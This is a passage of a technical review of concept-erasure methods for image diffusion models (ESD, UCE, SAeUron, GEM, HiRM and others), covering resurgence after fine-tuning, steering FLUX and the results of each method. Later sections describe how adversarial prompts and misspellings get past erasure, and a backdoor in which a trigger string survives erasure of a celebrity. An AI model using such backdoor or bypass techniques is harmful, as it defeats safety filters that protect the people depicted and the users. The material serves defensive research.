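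UCE's stability is surprising, since textual inversion recovered objects from UCE more often than from any other method that Lu and colleagues tested. UCE is probably stable because it only breaks the link between a name and a picture, and training on other people's names does little to repair that link. The celebrities also didn't reappear when Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained all the weights of the UCE models, or only the cross-attention layers that UCE edits. A model can therefore retain a concept and still be safe against accidental recovery. The result doesn't extend to unsafe content, where the rate was still 64.9% after UCE and before any fine-tuning, so little had been removed that could return.

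The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. The figure for celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% with ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE.

Models occasionally drew an erased object when prompted for something else. For example, a fine-tuned MACE model drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. This happened for less than 1% of 2,000 prompts with every method, and three methods had no such cases.

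Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified linear model. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in certain directions. Unless these are at right angles to the directions that belong to the erased concept, part of the push goes towards the concept:

push along the erased directions ≥ 2 · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · √γ

Here γ is the overlap between the two sets of directions, from 0 to 1, and ᾱₜ is close to 0 when the latent is mostly noise. With ᾱₜ = 0.75 and γ = 0.04, the push is at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The team defines γ as the smallest overlap of any fine-tuning direction, so one direction at right angles to the concept reduces the bound to zero, even if other directions overlap with it. The formula therefore doesn't establish the team's conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. It offers a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for resurgence comes from the experiments.

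George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), a separate team, report the same main finding in *The Illusion of Unlearning*: erased concepts revive after fine-tuning, even on general or unrelated material. They fine-tuned each edited model on ten concepts in sequence, and their targets included golf balls, Van Gogh's style and celebrities. They also tentatively explain why "mapping-based" methods are unstable. If that term covers every method that maps a concept to a replacement, it would include UCE, which hardly changed in the earlier study. Stability may therefore depend more on how a method maps concepts than on whether it maps them.

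*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, presented in 2026, reports that many unlearning methods seem to work mainly because a network's last-layer features no longer line up with its classifier. This resembles avoidance, since the output changes much more than the information behind it. Researchers have seen relearning in language models too.

### What the edited weights reveal

Each of these tests starts from a known concept. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues asked whether an outsider could work out what a publisher had erased. They compared the original weights with the edited ones and searched a list of candidate words for those that best explained the difference. They didn't need to know the erasure method or generate any images.

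The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 covered models edited with twelve methods, some with one concept erased and others with up to 20. A result counted as correct only if it included every erased concept and no others, and average accuracy for the twelve methods ranged from 98% to 100%. Accuracy was equally high on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, with two methods tested on each. The comparison also identified every concept erased with STEREO, even though STEREO resists inputs found by search.

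Comparing pictures from the two models works much less well. When ESD had erased one concept, this method identified it 82% of the time. When ESD had erased five, the method found only 16% of them, even though Deng and colleagues had supplied the correct number of concepts. One reason is that erasing a concept also changes pictures of neighbouring concepts, so the targets don't stand out.

The finding is a problem for publishers who erase people from a model at those people's request, because the edited file could reveal who asked. However, the outsider needs both the original weights and a list of candidates that includes the erased concept. The original weights are easy to get for Stable Diffusion but not for a model that a company has released only in edited form. The main tests used everyday objects, and a private person's name is much less likely to be on a candidate list than "church"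 or "golf ball".

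## Finding and switching off concepts with sparse autoencoders

ESD and UCE change a model's weights without showing which parts of the model represent the erased concept. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) tried to find those parts first by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features. They looked for features that were active when Stable Diffusion generated a cat or a cartoon, then altered those features during generation to erase the concept, leaving the weights unchanged.

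### Training on the denoiser's activations

The autoencoder learns from the output of one cross-attention block in the U-Net. At each denoising step, this block produces a grid of 16 × 16 vectors, one for each patch of the picture, with 1,280 numbers each. Every vector is a separate training example, so a picture generated in 50 steps provides 12,800 of them. Because the examples come from all the steps, one autoencoder can handle both the rough early stages of a picture and the detailed late ones. If x is one of these vectors, the autoencoder computes feature activations z and a reconstruction x̂:

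z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The autoencoder has 20,480 features, but TopK keeps only the 32 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In training, 32 is an average, so a detailed patch can use more features than a plain background. The loss is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. Many sparse autoencoders add a penalty for active features, but here TopK enforces sparsity directly. The auxiliary term trains features that have stopped activating to reconstruct the input too.

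Suppose x is (2.2, 0.9), b is zero, and TopK keeps two of the autoencoder's three features. The encoder gives 2 for "ears", 1 for "fur" and 0.3 for "grass", so TopK sets "grass" to zero. If "ears" has the direction (1, 0) and "fur" has (0, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 1) and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

### Scoring features and reversing them

To find the features for a concept, Cywiński and Deja average each feature's activation over pictures with the concept and over pictures without it. They divide each average by the total for all features over the same pictures, then subtract the share without the concept from the share with it. The result is the feature's score, which they calculate separately for every denoising step.

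| Feature | Average, cat pictures | Average, other pictures | Share, cats | Share, others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Fur | 0.30 | 0.15 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Grass | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30% | 60% | −0.3 |

The method selects the features with the highest scores, here only "ears". During generation, it changes a selected feature wherever its activation f is above its overall average:

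new activation = γ · μ_cat · f

Here μ_cat is the feature's average activation in cat pictures and γ is a negative number. With γ = −1, the "ears" activation goes from 2 to −1 × 0.40 × 2 = −0.8. The decoder turns the features back into a vector, and the method adds the original reconstruction error, (0.2, −0.1), to get (−0.6, 0.9). Only the number for "ears" has changed. The next block of the U-Net takes this vector as its input.

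Switching the features off has little effect. In a test on cats, dogs and towers with 15 features per object, setting the features to zero removed the object from 6% of pictures, while setting γ = −20 removed it from 95%. The method therefore works mainly by pushing the picture away from the concept, as ESD does. Information about the object probably also reaches the picture through other features, other blocks or the reconstruction error, and a strong push overrides it.

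### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark of styles and objects. To build it, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial photo service to convert every photograph into 60 styles. This produced 24,000 stylised pictures, each labelled by object and style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection and trained a classifier to recognise both labels.

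This makes styles much easier to score. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, recognised the intended style in only 56.7% of pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 fine-tuned on the same collection. The equivalent figure for UnlearnCanvas was 98%. However, its styles are photo filters, and a painter's style may be harder to separate from the subjects they painted.

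The benchmark reports three accuracy scores. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures generated for the erased concept that the classifier does not recognise as that concept. In-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures generated for other concepts of the same kind that it recognises correctly, such as other styles after one style is erased. Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same measure for concepts of the other kind, such as objects after a style is erased. A model that produced only noise could score close to 100% on unlearning accuracy, so the three scores have to be read together.

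The table compares SAeUron with three methods that change the weights.

| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

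SAeUron scores higher than SalUn on all three measures for styles and lower on all three for objects. Its average over the six scores is 94.0%, the highest of the ten methods in the paper, compared with 92.4% for SalUn. UCE preserved related concepts best in EraseBench, but here it is the worst at preserving other concepts.

The comparison somewhat favours SAeUron. Cywiński and Deja copied the other methods' scores from the UnlearnCanvas paper but tuned SAeUron's number of features and γ separately for every object. They also trained the autoencoder on pictures of the styles and objects they later erased. An autoencoder trained on only half of their 50 styles erased 99.8% of those styles but 51.0% of the others. A company asked to erase a style that was not in the training data might therefore have to retrain the autoencoder.

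SAeUron's clearest advantage is in erasing many concepts. When Zhang and colleagues used the older methods to erase six styles one after another, UCE's average retain accuracy fell from 81.4% to 29.4% after the second style, and with some methods, erasing a new style partly brought back earlier ones. SAeUron only has to alter a few more features for each added style. With 49 of the 50 styles blocked, it erased 99.3% of them and kept the remaining style in 96.7% of pictures, averaged over three choices of that style.

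### Checking what a feature means

This work needs an open model, because an online service returns the picture but not the model's activations. Full access also lets researchers check features visually. Cywiński and Deja overlaid each feature's activation on the picture and found that features for butterflies were active on the butterfly, whatever the style. For a stronger test, they gave the model an empty prompt and increased the features for a style such as Picasso's. The pictures took on that style, so the features influence the picture as well as being active when the style is present.

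The same checks can explain a failure. The next table shows how often the classifier recognised four animals after SAeUron erased one of them.

| Erased | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 99.6% |
| Dogs | 4.2% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 99.6% |
| Rabbits | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 12.6% |
| Fish | 99.4% | 100.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

Erasing cats also erased dogs and nearly all rabbits. Cywiński and Deja traced the overlap between cats and dogs to one feature, active in the first 10 of 100 denoising steps, that helps to draw the heads of both animals. Such losses barely show in the average retain accuracy of 95.5%, because each erased object is scored on the 19 others, and losing one of them completely lowers that score by only about 5 points. The average for erasure also hides wide variation between objects. Frogs and jellyfish disappeared completely, but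 the classifier still recognised people in 91.4% of pictures after SAeUron was meant to erase them.

The choice of layer may explain some of the difference between styles and objects. Cywiński and Deja chose the blocks by removing one cross-attention block at a time and checking how the images changed. Removing one particular block took away almost all of the style, but objects stayed visible in a degraded form whichever block was removed. An autoencoder attached to one block can therefore control most of a style but only part of an object.

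The autoencoders also leave 18% to 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Adding the reconstruction error back helps preserve the rest of the image, but it also restores any trace of the concept in that error.

### Nudity, violence and attacks

For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained a new autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 everyday captions and two prompts for naked people. On the I2P prompts, SAeUron, their method, reduced NudeNet detections from 743 to 18, compared with 123 for ESD-u and 28 for AdvUnlearn, and FID and CLIP score hardly changed. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for altered prompts, succeeded against SAeUron on 1.4% of 143 prompts, compared with 76.1% for ESD and 2.1% for EraseDiff. The difference between SAeUron and EraseDiff is one prompt.

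SAeUron barely reduced broader categories of content such as hate and violence. The Q16 classifier flagged 44.6% of the images it produced as inappropriate, compared with 46.9% for the unedited model and 31.1% for ESD-x. Cywiński and Deja suggest that the features represent visible parts, such as ears or whiskers, and that violence has no fixed set of parts.

As with SLD, anyone who has the model files can leave out the intervention. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge this and recommend the method only where users have no direct access to the model. A company could use open weights to find the features and then offer the filtered model as an online service. The filter would add about 2% to generation time.

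### Other ways to organise the features

Researchers can also attach an autoencoder to the text encoder, as Kim and Ghadiyaram did in *Concept Steerers* (2025). Their method finds directions for a concept in the prompt's vectors before cross-attention uses them. Mansi and colleagues include this method and SAeUron in their library as methods that act during generation. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that working only on the text encoder leaves a model open to attacks that exploit its deeper layers. This is plausible, but the paper proposes a competing method.

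SAeUron can spread one concept over several features. It used a single feature for cats but 25 for people and 30 for trees. *SAEmnesia* tries to fix this by labelling the concepts during training so that each gets one feature, and reports that this reduces the search for settings by 96.67%. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets a concept use many features but trains the autoencoder to give different concepts different patterns of activation. Either approach might separate cats from dogs better than SAeUron does, but both require labels, while SAeUron's autoencoder learns without them.

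### Steering FLUX

SAeUron's autoencoders can't simply move to FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention blocks. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, used a simpler tool there, a steering vector, which needs no autoencoder. They ran FLUX.1 on pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as "an elephant" and the same prompt with "in cyberpunk style", and averaged the difference in activations. Objects took 20 pairs and nudity 135. During generation, they subtract the resulting direction v from the activations X:

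X̃ = X − α · v

The strength α depends on how similar the prompt is to the concept and on whether a small classifier still detects the concept in the activations. The output for an unrelated prompt should therefore change little.

Konovalova and colleagues had to choose a new place to intervene in FLUX, so they steer the text tokens after the block has finished, along with a summary vector of the prompt from CLIP. Each FLUX block adds an update to its input, and correcting only the update would leave the style in the input. Suppose that for one number, the cyberpunk prompt has an input of 3 and an update of 2, for an output of 5, while the plain prompt has an input of 1 and an update of 1, for an output of 2. Correcting only the update gives 3 + 1 = 4, while correcting the block's output gives 2, which matches the plain prompt.

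They tested two versions of the model, FLUX.1[dev] at 28 denoising steps and the faster FLUX.1[schnell] at 4. On the I2P prompts, nudity detections fell from 605 to 152 on dev and from 612 to 105 on schnell. When they used schnell's vectors on dev, the count was 156, so the vectors didn't have to be relearned for a closely related model. One vector from the first denoising step worked about as well as separate vectors for every step.

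These reductions of 83% and 75% are smaller than SAeUron's 98% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same prompts and detector threshold. The models and methods differ, so the gap doesn't show that FLUX is harder to control. The order is reversed for the broader categories. SHIFT suppressed seven kinds of inappropriate content together on schnell and lowered the share of images that Q16 flagged from 40.6% to 14.0%. For violence alone, the share fell from 36.0% to 7.7%. A direction computed from pairs of prompts may capture an abstract theme better than features for visible parts.

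Steering was less reliable for small details. At the highest strength tested, glasses still appeared in 52.2% of pictures, down from 93.2%, and hats in 47.8%, down from 90.0%. Steering also changed pictures it was supposed to leave alone. After steering erased Snoopy, pictures of dogs matched their prompts almost as well as before, but their FID from the original pictures was about 65. Like SAeUron, SHIFT leaves the concept in the weights, and Konovalova and colleagues intend it for hosted models.

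## Erasure methods moved to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Konovalova and colleagues had to find a new place to intervene in FLUX before their steering vectors worked. Teams that adapted older erasure methods to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 faced the same problem and couldn't always solve it. When a method fails on a new model, the idea behind it may not suit transformers, or the adaptation may be poor, and published results often don't show which.

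### What the older methods relied on

UCE's formula needs a fixed vector for each concept, but joint attention keeps changing the prompt's vectors. When FLUX generates an image in 28 steps, a block in the middle of the model receives a different vector for "Van Gogh" at each step, and it receives 28 more for another image.

Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, therefore applied UCE only to the layers where text enters FLUX. One of these layers takes T5's output and another takes a summary vector from CLIP, before any block changes them. Stable Diffusion 3 combines the T5 and CLIP vectors before they reach the corresponding layers, and the team couldn't apply UCE to it.

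ESD is easier to move, because velocities can replace predicted noise in its training target. But ESD-x trains cross-attention layers, which FLUX doesn't have, so Grebe and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the query and key matrices of the dual-stream blocks, which keep separate matrices for text and image. The adapters had about 7.5 million parameters, or 0.06% of the model. The team also varied the training length by type of target, from 100 steps for celebrities to 500 for nudity. The original ESD paper used 1,000 steps for every target.

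Receler and STEREO were left out because the methods or their existing code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. Receler adds its own layers after a model's cross-attention layers, which FLUX doesn't have. STEREO's search for prompts seems less tied to the architecture, so the obstacle there may have been the code.

T5 also makes it harder for erasure methods to find words close in meaning to the target. Fan and colleagues compared T5's vector for "nude" with its whole vocabulary of more than 30,000 words, and the closest matches were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output in FLUX is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's in Stable Diffusion 1 (256 × 4,096 numbers compared with 77 × 768), so searching through many candidate prompts during training takes a lot of computation.

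### Training the transformer

EraseAnything, published in 2025, was designed for these models. It trains LoRA adapters with a version of ESD's loss adapted to velocities, plus a penalty on the attention weights between the image and the erased word. The method can locate these weights because joint attention still computes separate ones for each word. Fan and colleagues also tried setting them to zero, but a misspelling such as "Nikke" for "Nike" brought the concept back. EraseAnything shuffles the words of the prompt during training so that the adapters don't just learn to suppress a particular position.

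A second set of losses protects other concepts. One loss keeps the model's predictions for those concepts unchanged. Another makes the attention pattern for the erased word resemble the patterns for unrelated words and differ from the pattern for a synonym. GPT-4o picks the unrelated words because T5's word similarities are unreliable.

EraseAnything++, Fan and colleagues' successor to EraseAnything, changes how training balances erasure and preservation. At each step, it compares the direction that improves erasure with the direction that improves preservation, and corrects the erasure direction if the two conflict by more than a set tolerance. Suppose that for two weights these directions are (3, −2) and (0, 1), and the tolerance is 0.5. A step along (3, −2) would harm preservation by 2, so the method changes it to (3, −0.5), which harms preservation by only 0.5. In practice, the method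 estimates the correction from changes in the preservation loss to avoid computing both directions separately. Fan and colleagues extended the method to video and report better erasure and image quality than earlier methods, but most tests by other teams use the original EraseAnything.

GEM, the method that Grebe and colleagues propose, gives the model a safe replacement to move towards and the erased concept to move away from. Its loss is:

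L = max(0, d_safe − η · d_erased)

Both distances are measured from the edited model's prediction for the erased prompt, one to the frozen model's prediction for the safe prompt and the other to its prediction for the erased prompt. Suppose that, for one number in the output, the frozen model predicts 3 for the erased prompt, "Albert Einstein", and 1 for the safe prompt, "a person". The edited model starts at 3, so it is 2 away from the safe prediction and 0 from the erased one, and with η = 1 the loss is 2. Once its prediction reaches 2, it is equally far from both, and the loss is zero. GEM applies this loss to several early denoising steps of the same picture at once, which makes better use of each picture generated for training.

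The table gives results for nudity on FLUX.1[dev]. The first two columns show the share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity, for 931 I2P prompts and for 100 pictures from prompts that explicitly asked for it. FID here measures distance from the unedited model's pictures.

| Method | I2P | Plain requests | FID | Minutes to erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.2% | 77% | 0 | – |
| UCE | 18.7% | 73% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
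| EraseAnything | 17.7% | 42% | 3.8 | – |
| ESD | 17.6% | 56% | 4.1 | 32 |
| Ablating Concepts | 12.4% | 53% | 8.1 | 35 |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% | 42% | 8.3 | 16 |
| GEM | 6.8% | 10% | 8.2 | 3.5 |

GEM removed the most nudity, but it also changed ordinary pictures about twice as much as ESD did. In a variant that trained on fewer denoising steps, a small increase in η, from 0.9 to 1.0, reduced nudity on plain requests from 13% to 0% but raised FID from 9.8 to 16.0.

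EraseFlow, the strongest earlier method in the table, trains on whole denoising paths and makes the erased prompt follow the path of a safe one. Grebe and colleagues show that, on flow-matching models, its loss reduces approximately to matching the frozen model's prediction for the safe prompt, which is close to what Ablating Concepts did in 2023. When Grebe and colleagues simplified the loss in stages, the I2P rate stayed between 8.5% and 10.0%, so the simpler version seems to work about as well.

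In a small test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one more round of training abruptly changed the results of EraseFlow, an erasure method adapted to the model. After 14 rounds, the model still drew the cartoon character Stitch in about 77% of pictures. After 15, it never drew him, but it drew Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy in only 31% of the pictures that should have shown them. With GEM, the model drew Stitch in 2% of pictures and the other three characters in 90% of theirs.

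### Correcting values and velocities during generation

Other methods leave the weights alone. Zhou and colleagues designed Uni-AdaVD to act on the attention values, which had decided between cat and dog in their swapping test on FLUX. It removes the part of each text value v that points in the concept's direction u:

v_new = v − δ · (u·v / u·u) · u

If v is (3, 2), u is (1, 0) and δ is 1, the result is (0, 2). The strength δ rises with the similarity between v and u, so words unrelated to the concept change little. For T5, the method finds u by averaging all the words in the concept's description. In FLUX, it acts only in the dual-stream blocks, because the later blocks mix text and image too closely.

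Zhou and colleagues tested it and several older methods on three models. The table shows the reduction in nudity detections, calculated from their counts.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80% | 18% | 45% |
| Ablating Concepts | 34% | 19% | 40% |
| UCE | 86% | 65% | 63% |
| AdaVD | 77% | 37% | 79% |
| Uni-AdaVD | 94% | 68% | 83% |
| EraseAnything | – | 73% | 89% |

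Every method tested on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX removed less from FLUX. AdaVD, the team's earlier version of Uni-AdaVD, was designed for CLIP. Both use the same projection, so the gap between AdaVD's 37% and Uni-AdaVD's 68% on FLUX comes from how each represents the concept and sets the erasure strength. EraseAnything removed more than either, but Uni-AdaVD changed everyday pictures less, with an FID of 24.2 on FLUX compared with EraseAnything's 30.6.

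Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, act on the velocity. At each step, their method (DVE) computes the model's velocity for the erased concept and for a safe alternative, such as "a painting by Van Gogh" and "a painting". The difference, Δ = v_safe − v_erased, points away from the concept. The method then measures how far the velocity v for the user's prompt points along Δ:

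s = v·Δ / ‖Δ‖

If s falls below a threshold τ, the method adds γ(τ − s) · Δ/‖Δ‖ to v, where γ sets the strength. For example, suppose v_safe is (1, 2) and v_erased is (1, −2), so Δ is (0, 4). With τ = 0 and γ = 1, a prompt with velocity (3, −2) has s = −2, and the correction changes its velocity to (3, 0). A prompt with velocity (3, 1) has s = 1, so its velocity doesn't change.

On the I2P prompts, DVE reduced nudity detections on FLUX from 605 to 146, and FID hardly changed. Without the threshold, a similar correction left 22 detections, but FID roughly doubled, from 21.3 to 41.5. The two extra predictions per step triple the time per image, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Computing the direction in advance removes almost all of this delay, but leaves 226 detections and raises FID to 25.3.

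DVE's test on painters shows that a benchmark can also fail to carry over to FLUX. Zhang and colleagues used a style classifier that other researchers had used on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even before any erasure, it never ranked the intended painter first for FLUX's pictures in the style of Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci or Picasso, so its first guesses could not show whether a method had erased a style. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top five guesses for only 22% of the unedited model's pictures, which means the differences between methods rest on very few images.

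### Editing only the CLIP encoder

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) presents HiRM, a method that changes only the first block of the CLIP text encoder and leaves the diffusion transformer unchanged. Its loss is applied to the output of the encoder's last block. For prompts containing "Van Gogh", it pushes that output towards random vectors or towards the vectors for "painting".

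They separated the two places because earlier work had traced visual attributes to the first block, while a word's full meaning forms only by the last block. When they applied a similar loss directly to the first block's output, the share of Stable Diffusion pictures showing nudity fell from 24.8% to 0.75%. But the CLIP score for everyday captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187, so the encoder had lost much more than the concept of nudity.

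FLUX also uses CLIP, so Lee and colleagues could put the edited encoder into FLUX without further training. The table shows how often the pictures contained nudity before and after this change, which used the version of HiRM with random vectors. The MMA-Diffusion prompts are adversarial.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4, before | After | FLUX, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
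| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9% | 8.0% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

HiRM also works on FLUX, but its effect is weaker. The edit leaves FLUX's other text encoder, T5, unchanged, and T5 probably supplies some of the information that the edited CLIP encoder no longer provides. This agrees with the backdoor experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, in which attackers had to alter all three text encoders to override a whole prompt reliably.

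An edit may not transfer even between models that share an encoder. Diff-QuickFix, an older method that edits the same block with a formula, reduced the I2P rate on FLUX only from 4.49% to 4.44%. HiRM can also be combined with methods that train the denoiser, though this doesn't always help. With EraseAnything alone, FLUX produced nudity for 29.5% of one set of adversarial prompts, and adding HiRM reduced this to 3.2% with no change in CLIP score. But when HiRM was added to Ablating Concepts, the rate for MMA-Diffusion rose from 3.2% to 4.4%.

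### A failed method or a failed adaptation

Four sets of results for the same methods on FLUX differ widely. The table gives the reduction in nudity on I2P prompts, calculated from each team's figures. Zhang and colleagues quote the figures behind the first column from the EraseAnything paper.

| Method | EraseAnything paper | Zhou and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Grebe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
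| ESD | 16% | 18% | 35% | 13% |
| Ablating Concepts | 43% | 19% | 59% | 38% |
| UCE | 71% | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| EraseAnything | 67% | 73% | 41% | 12% |

The teams selected different prompts and used different detector settings, and the first two columns count detections while the others count pictures. These differences could explain why some columns are lower overall, but they less convincingly explain why UCE is the best of the four in the first column and the worst in the last two.

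It seems more likely that the EraseAnything paper used a much stronger adaptation of UCE than Lee or Grebe did. In that paper, UCE lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 30.9 to 24.6, a severe loss, while the score did not fall in the tests by Lee and by Grebe.

In other tests by Grebe and colleagues, the version of UCE that barely reduced nudity worked very well on names. After it erased Stitch or Son Goku, the character appeared in at most 1 of 100 pictures, and FLUX still drew the other cartoon characters in about 95% of cases. GEM did no better on Stitch and kept only 77% of the other characters after erasing Son Goku. These results show that the adaptation of UCE to FLUX works. The method probably failed on nudity because it changes how a word enters the model, which does little about content that the prompt only implies.

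Grebe and colleagues tested EraseAnything using the weights its developers published, so a faulty port can't explain its low figure in the last column. The measure, the prompts or overly optimistic results in the original report could each explain it.

ESD's seemingly consistent poor results on FLUX aren't independent of one another. Grebe and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both took their choice of layers for ESD from EraseAnything, and Zhang and colleagues ran some of their baselines with EraseAnything's code. A competitor's adaptation has therefore shaped much of the field's judgment of ESD on FLUX. That adaptation trains queries and keys, while Zhou and colleagues' swaps suggest that values matter more. But GEM trains the same matrices as the adaptation and removes far more nudity, so the choice of layers can't fully explain ESD's poor results.

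The wording of the target affects how the methods compare. When Grebe and colleagues replaced "nudity" with a longer description, UCE's I2P rate improved from 18.7% to 14.7%, while ESD's worsened from 17.6% to 19.7%.

A claim that a method can't run on a model may also reflect only one failed attempt. Grebe and colleagues couldn't apply UCE to Stable Diffusion 3, but Zhou and colleagues did, and it removed 63% of detections. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) also tests UCE on that model. The paper is unusually clear about the source of its baselines. The team ran five from their original authors' code and adapted ESD, UCE, SalUn and ConceptPrune itself.

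Many new methods still get only limited testing on transformers. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) mainly uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to save computation and adds a preliminary study of three concepts on FLUX. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also starts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but includes FLUX in its evaluation.

### Six methods on both models

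Tae and colleagues ran the same six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1[dev], with the same prompts and detector. One of the six, EAP, searches for the concepts that an erasure is most likely to damage and trains the model to preserve them. Another, ConceptPrune, removes the neurons most involved in generating the target concept. The table shows how often explicit nudity appeared after erasure and after the team retrained the erased models to recover it.

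| Method | Version 1.4, erased | FLUX, erased | Version 1.4, relearned | FLUX, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.7% | 3.5% | 35.8% | 33.3% |
| EAP | 1.8% | 1.8% | 33.3% | 53.7% |
| MACE | 1.8% | 2.1% | 20.0% | 58.2% |
| Ablating Concepts | 10.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| EraseAnything | 13.0% | 10.2% | 59.3% | 52.6% |
| ConceptPrune | 23.9% | 9.5% | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| Average | 8.6% | 7.6% | 40.3% | 50.5% |

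Before relearning, the averages are close, and ESD, EAP and MACE are the best three methods on both models. The worst is ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Ablating Concepts on FLUX. The methods' rankings on the two models have a correlation of about 0.58 (1 would mean the same order), but with only six methods, a correlation this high could easily arise by chance. The order within the top three means little. All the rates are multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 pictures per model, so ESD's 0.7% would be two pictures and EAP's 1.8% would be five.

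Similar averages also don't mean the methods removed the same share of nudity from each model. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the full set of I2P prompts, unedited FLUX produced much less nudity than version 1.4. Tae and colleagues used only the prompts most likely to produce nudity, so those rates don't apply directly to their results. If the gap is similar on their prompts, the 7.6% left on FLUX is a larger share of the nudity the unedited model produced than the similar percentage left on version 1.4.

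After relearning, the ranking of the six methods roughly reverses between version 1.4 and FLUX, with a rank correlation of −0.6. MACE resisted relearning best on version 1.4 and worst on FLUX, where its rate had been among the lowest before relearning. Six methods are too few to establish a reversal, but the results don't support choosing a method for FLUX by how well it resists relearning on version 1.4.

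They also can't show whether MACE itself is weak on transformers. Tae and colleagues used official code where it existed and ports elsewhere. MACE's original procedure includes a closed-form edit of cross-attention layers, which FLUX lacks, so adapting it to FLUX meant replacing that step. EraseAnything's developers built it for FLUX, so its poor result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may come from moving it to a U-Net.

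## Backdoors and erasure in the same model

The erasure tests in the previous sections all began with a clean model. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) examines erasure in a model that already contains a backdoor to the concept. In its scenario, an attacker trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw Morgan Freeman whenever a prompt contains a meaningless string of letters, then shares the altered model. Someone else downloads it and erases "Morgan Freeman". The erasure seems to have worked because his name no longer produces his face. The string may still produce it, but only the attacker knows to try it.

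The team call this an erasure evasion backdoor. In 2025 they called it ToxE, and its strongest version DISA.

### Shallow and deep links

Braun and colleagues linked the string to the celebrity in four ways. Two are attacks from earlier sections. Rickrolling changes the text encoder so that the string gets nearly the same vectors as the celebrity's name, and EvilEdit changes the cross-attention matrices so that the string gets nearly the same keys and values. In the third, the attacker only supplies training data, and the victim fine-tunes the model on a dataset in which 1% of the pictures show the celebrity and have the string in their captions.

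The fourth, deep version trains small adapters throughout the U-Net. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise for the celebrity's name, and the altered model learns to make the same prediction for the string. Other losses keep its predictions for other people and the empty prompt unchanged.

When the link is in the text encoder, the U-Net receives almost the same vectors for the string and the name, so a U-Net edit that blocks the name should also block the string. With a deep link, the string keeps its own vectors, and many U-Net layers help turn them into the face. An edit aimed at the name's vectors may then leave the string's path largely intact.

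Before any erasure, the deep backdoor produced the intended celebrity in 92% of pictures. FID, CLIP score and recognition of other celebrities hardly changed, so ordinary checks would not have exposed it. Poisoned data did more damage, lowering recognition of other celebrities from 92% to 77%.

### Which links survived

The main test used ten celebrities, one at a time, and six erasure methods. For each celebrity, the team generated 250 pictures from prompts containing the string and identified the faces with a classifier that can recognize 2,300 celebrities. The table shows how often the string still produced the erased person.

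| Erasure method | Poisoned data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 37.8% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 82.5% |
| ESD | 20.8% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 55.0% |
| MACE | 43.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| RECE | 80.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Receler | 36.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.3% | 44.1% | 7.7% | 57.1% |

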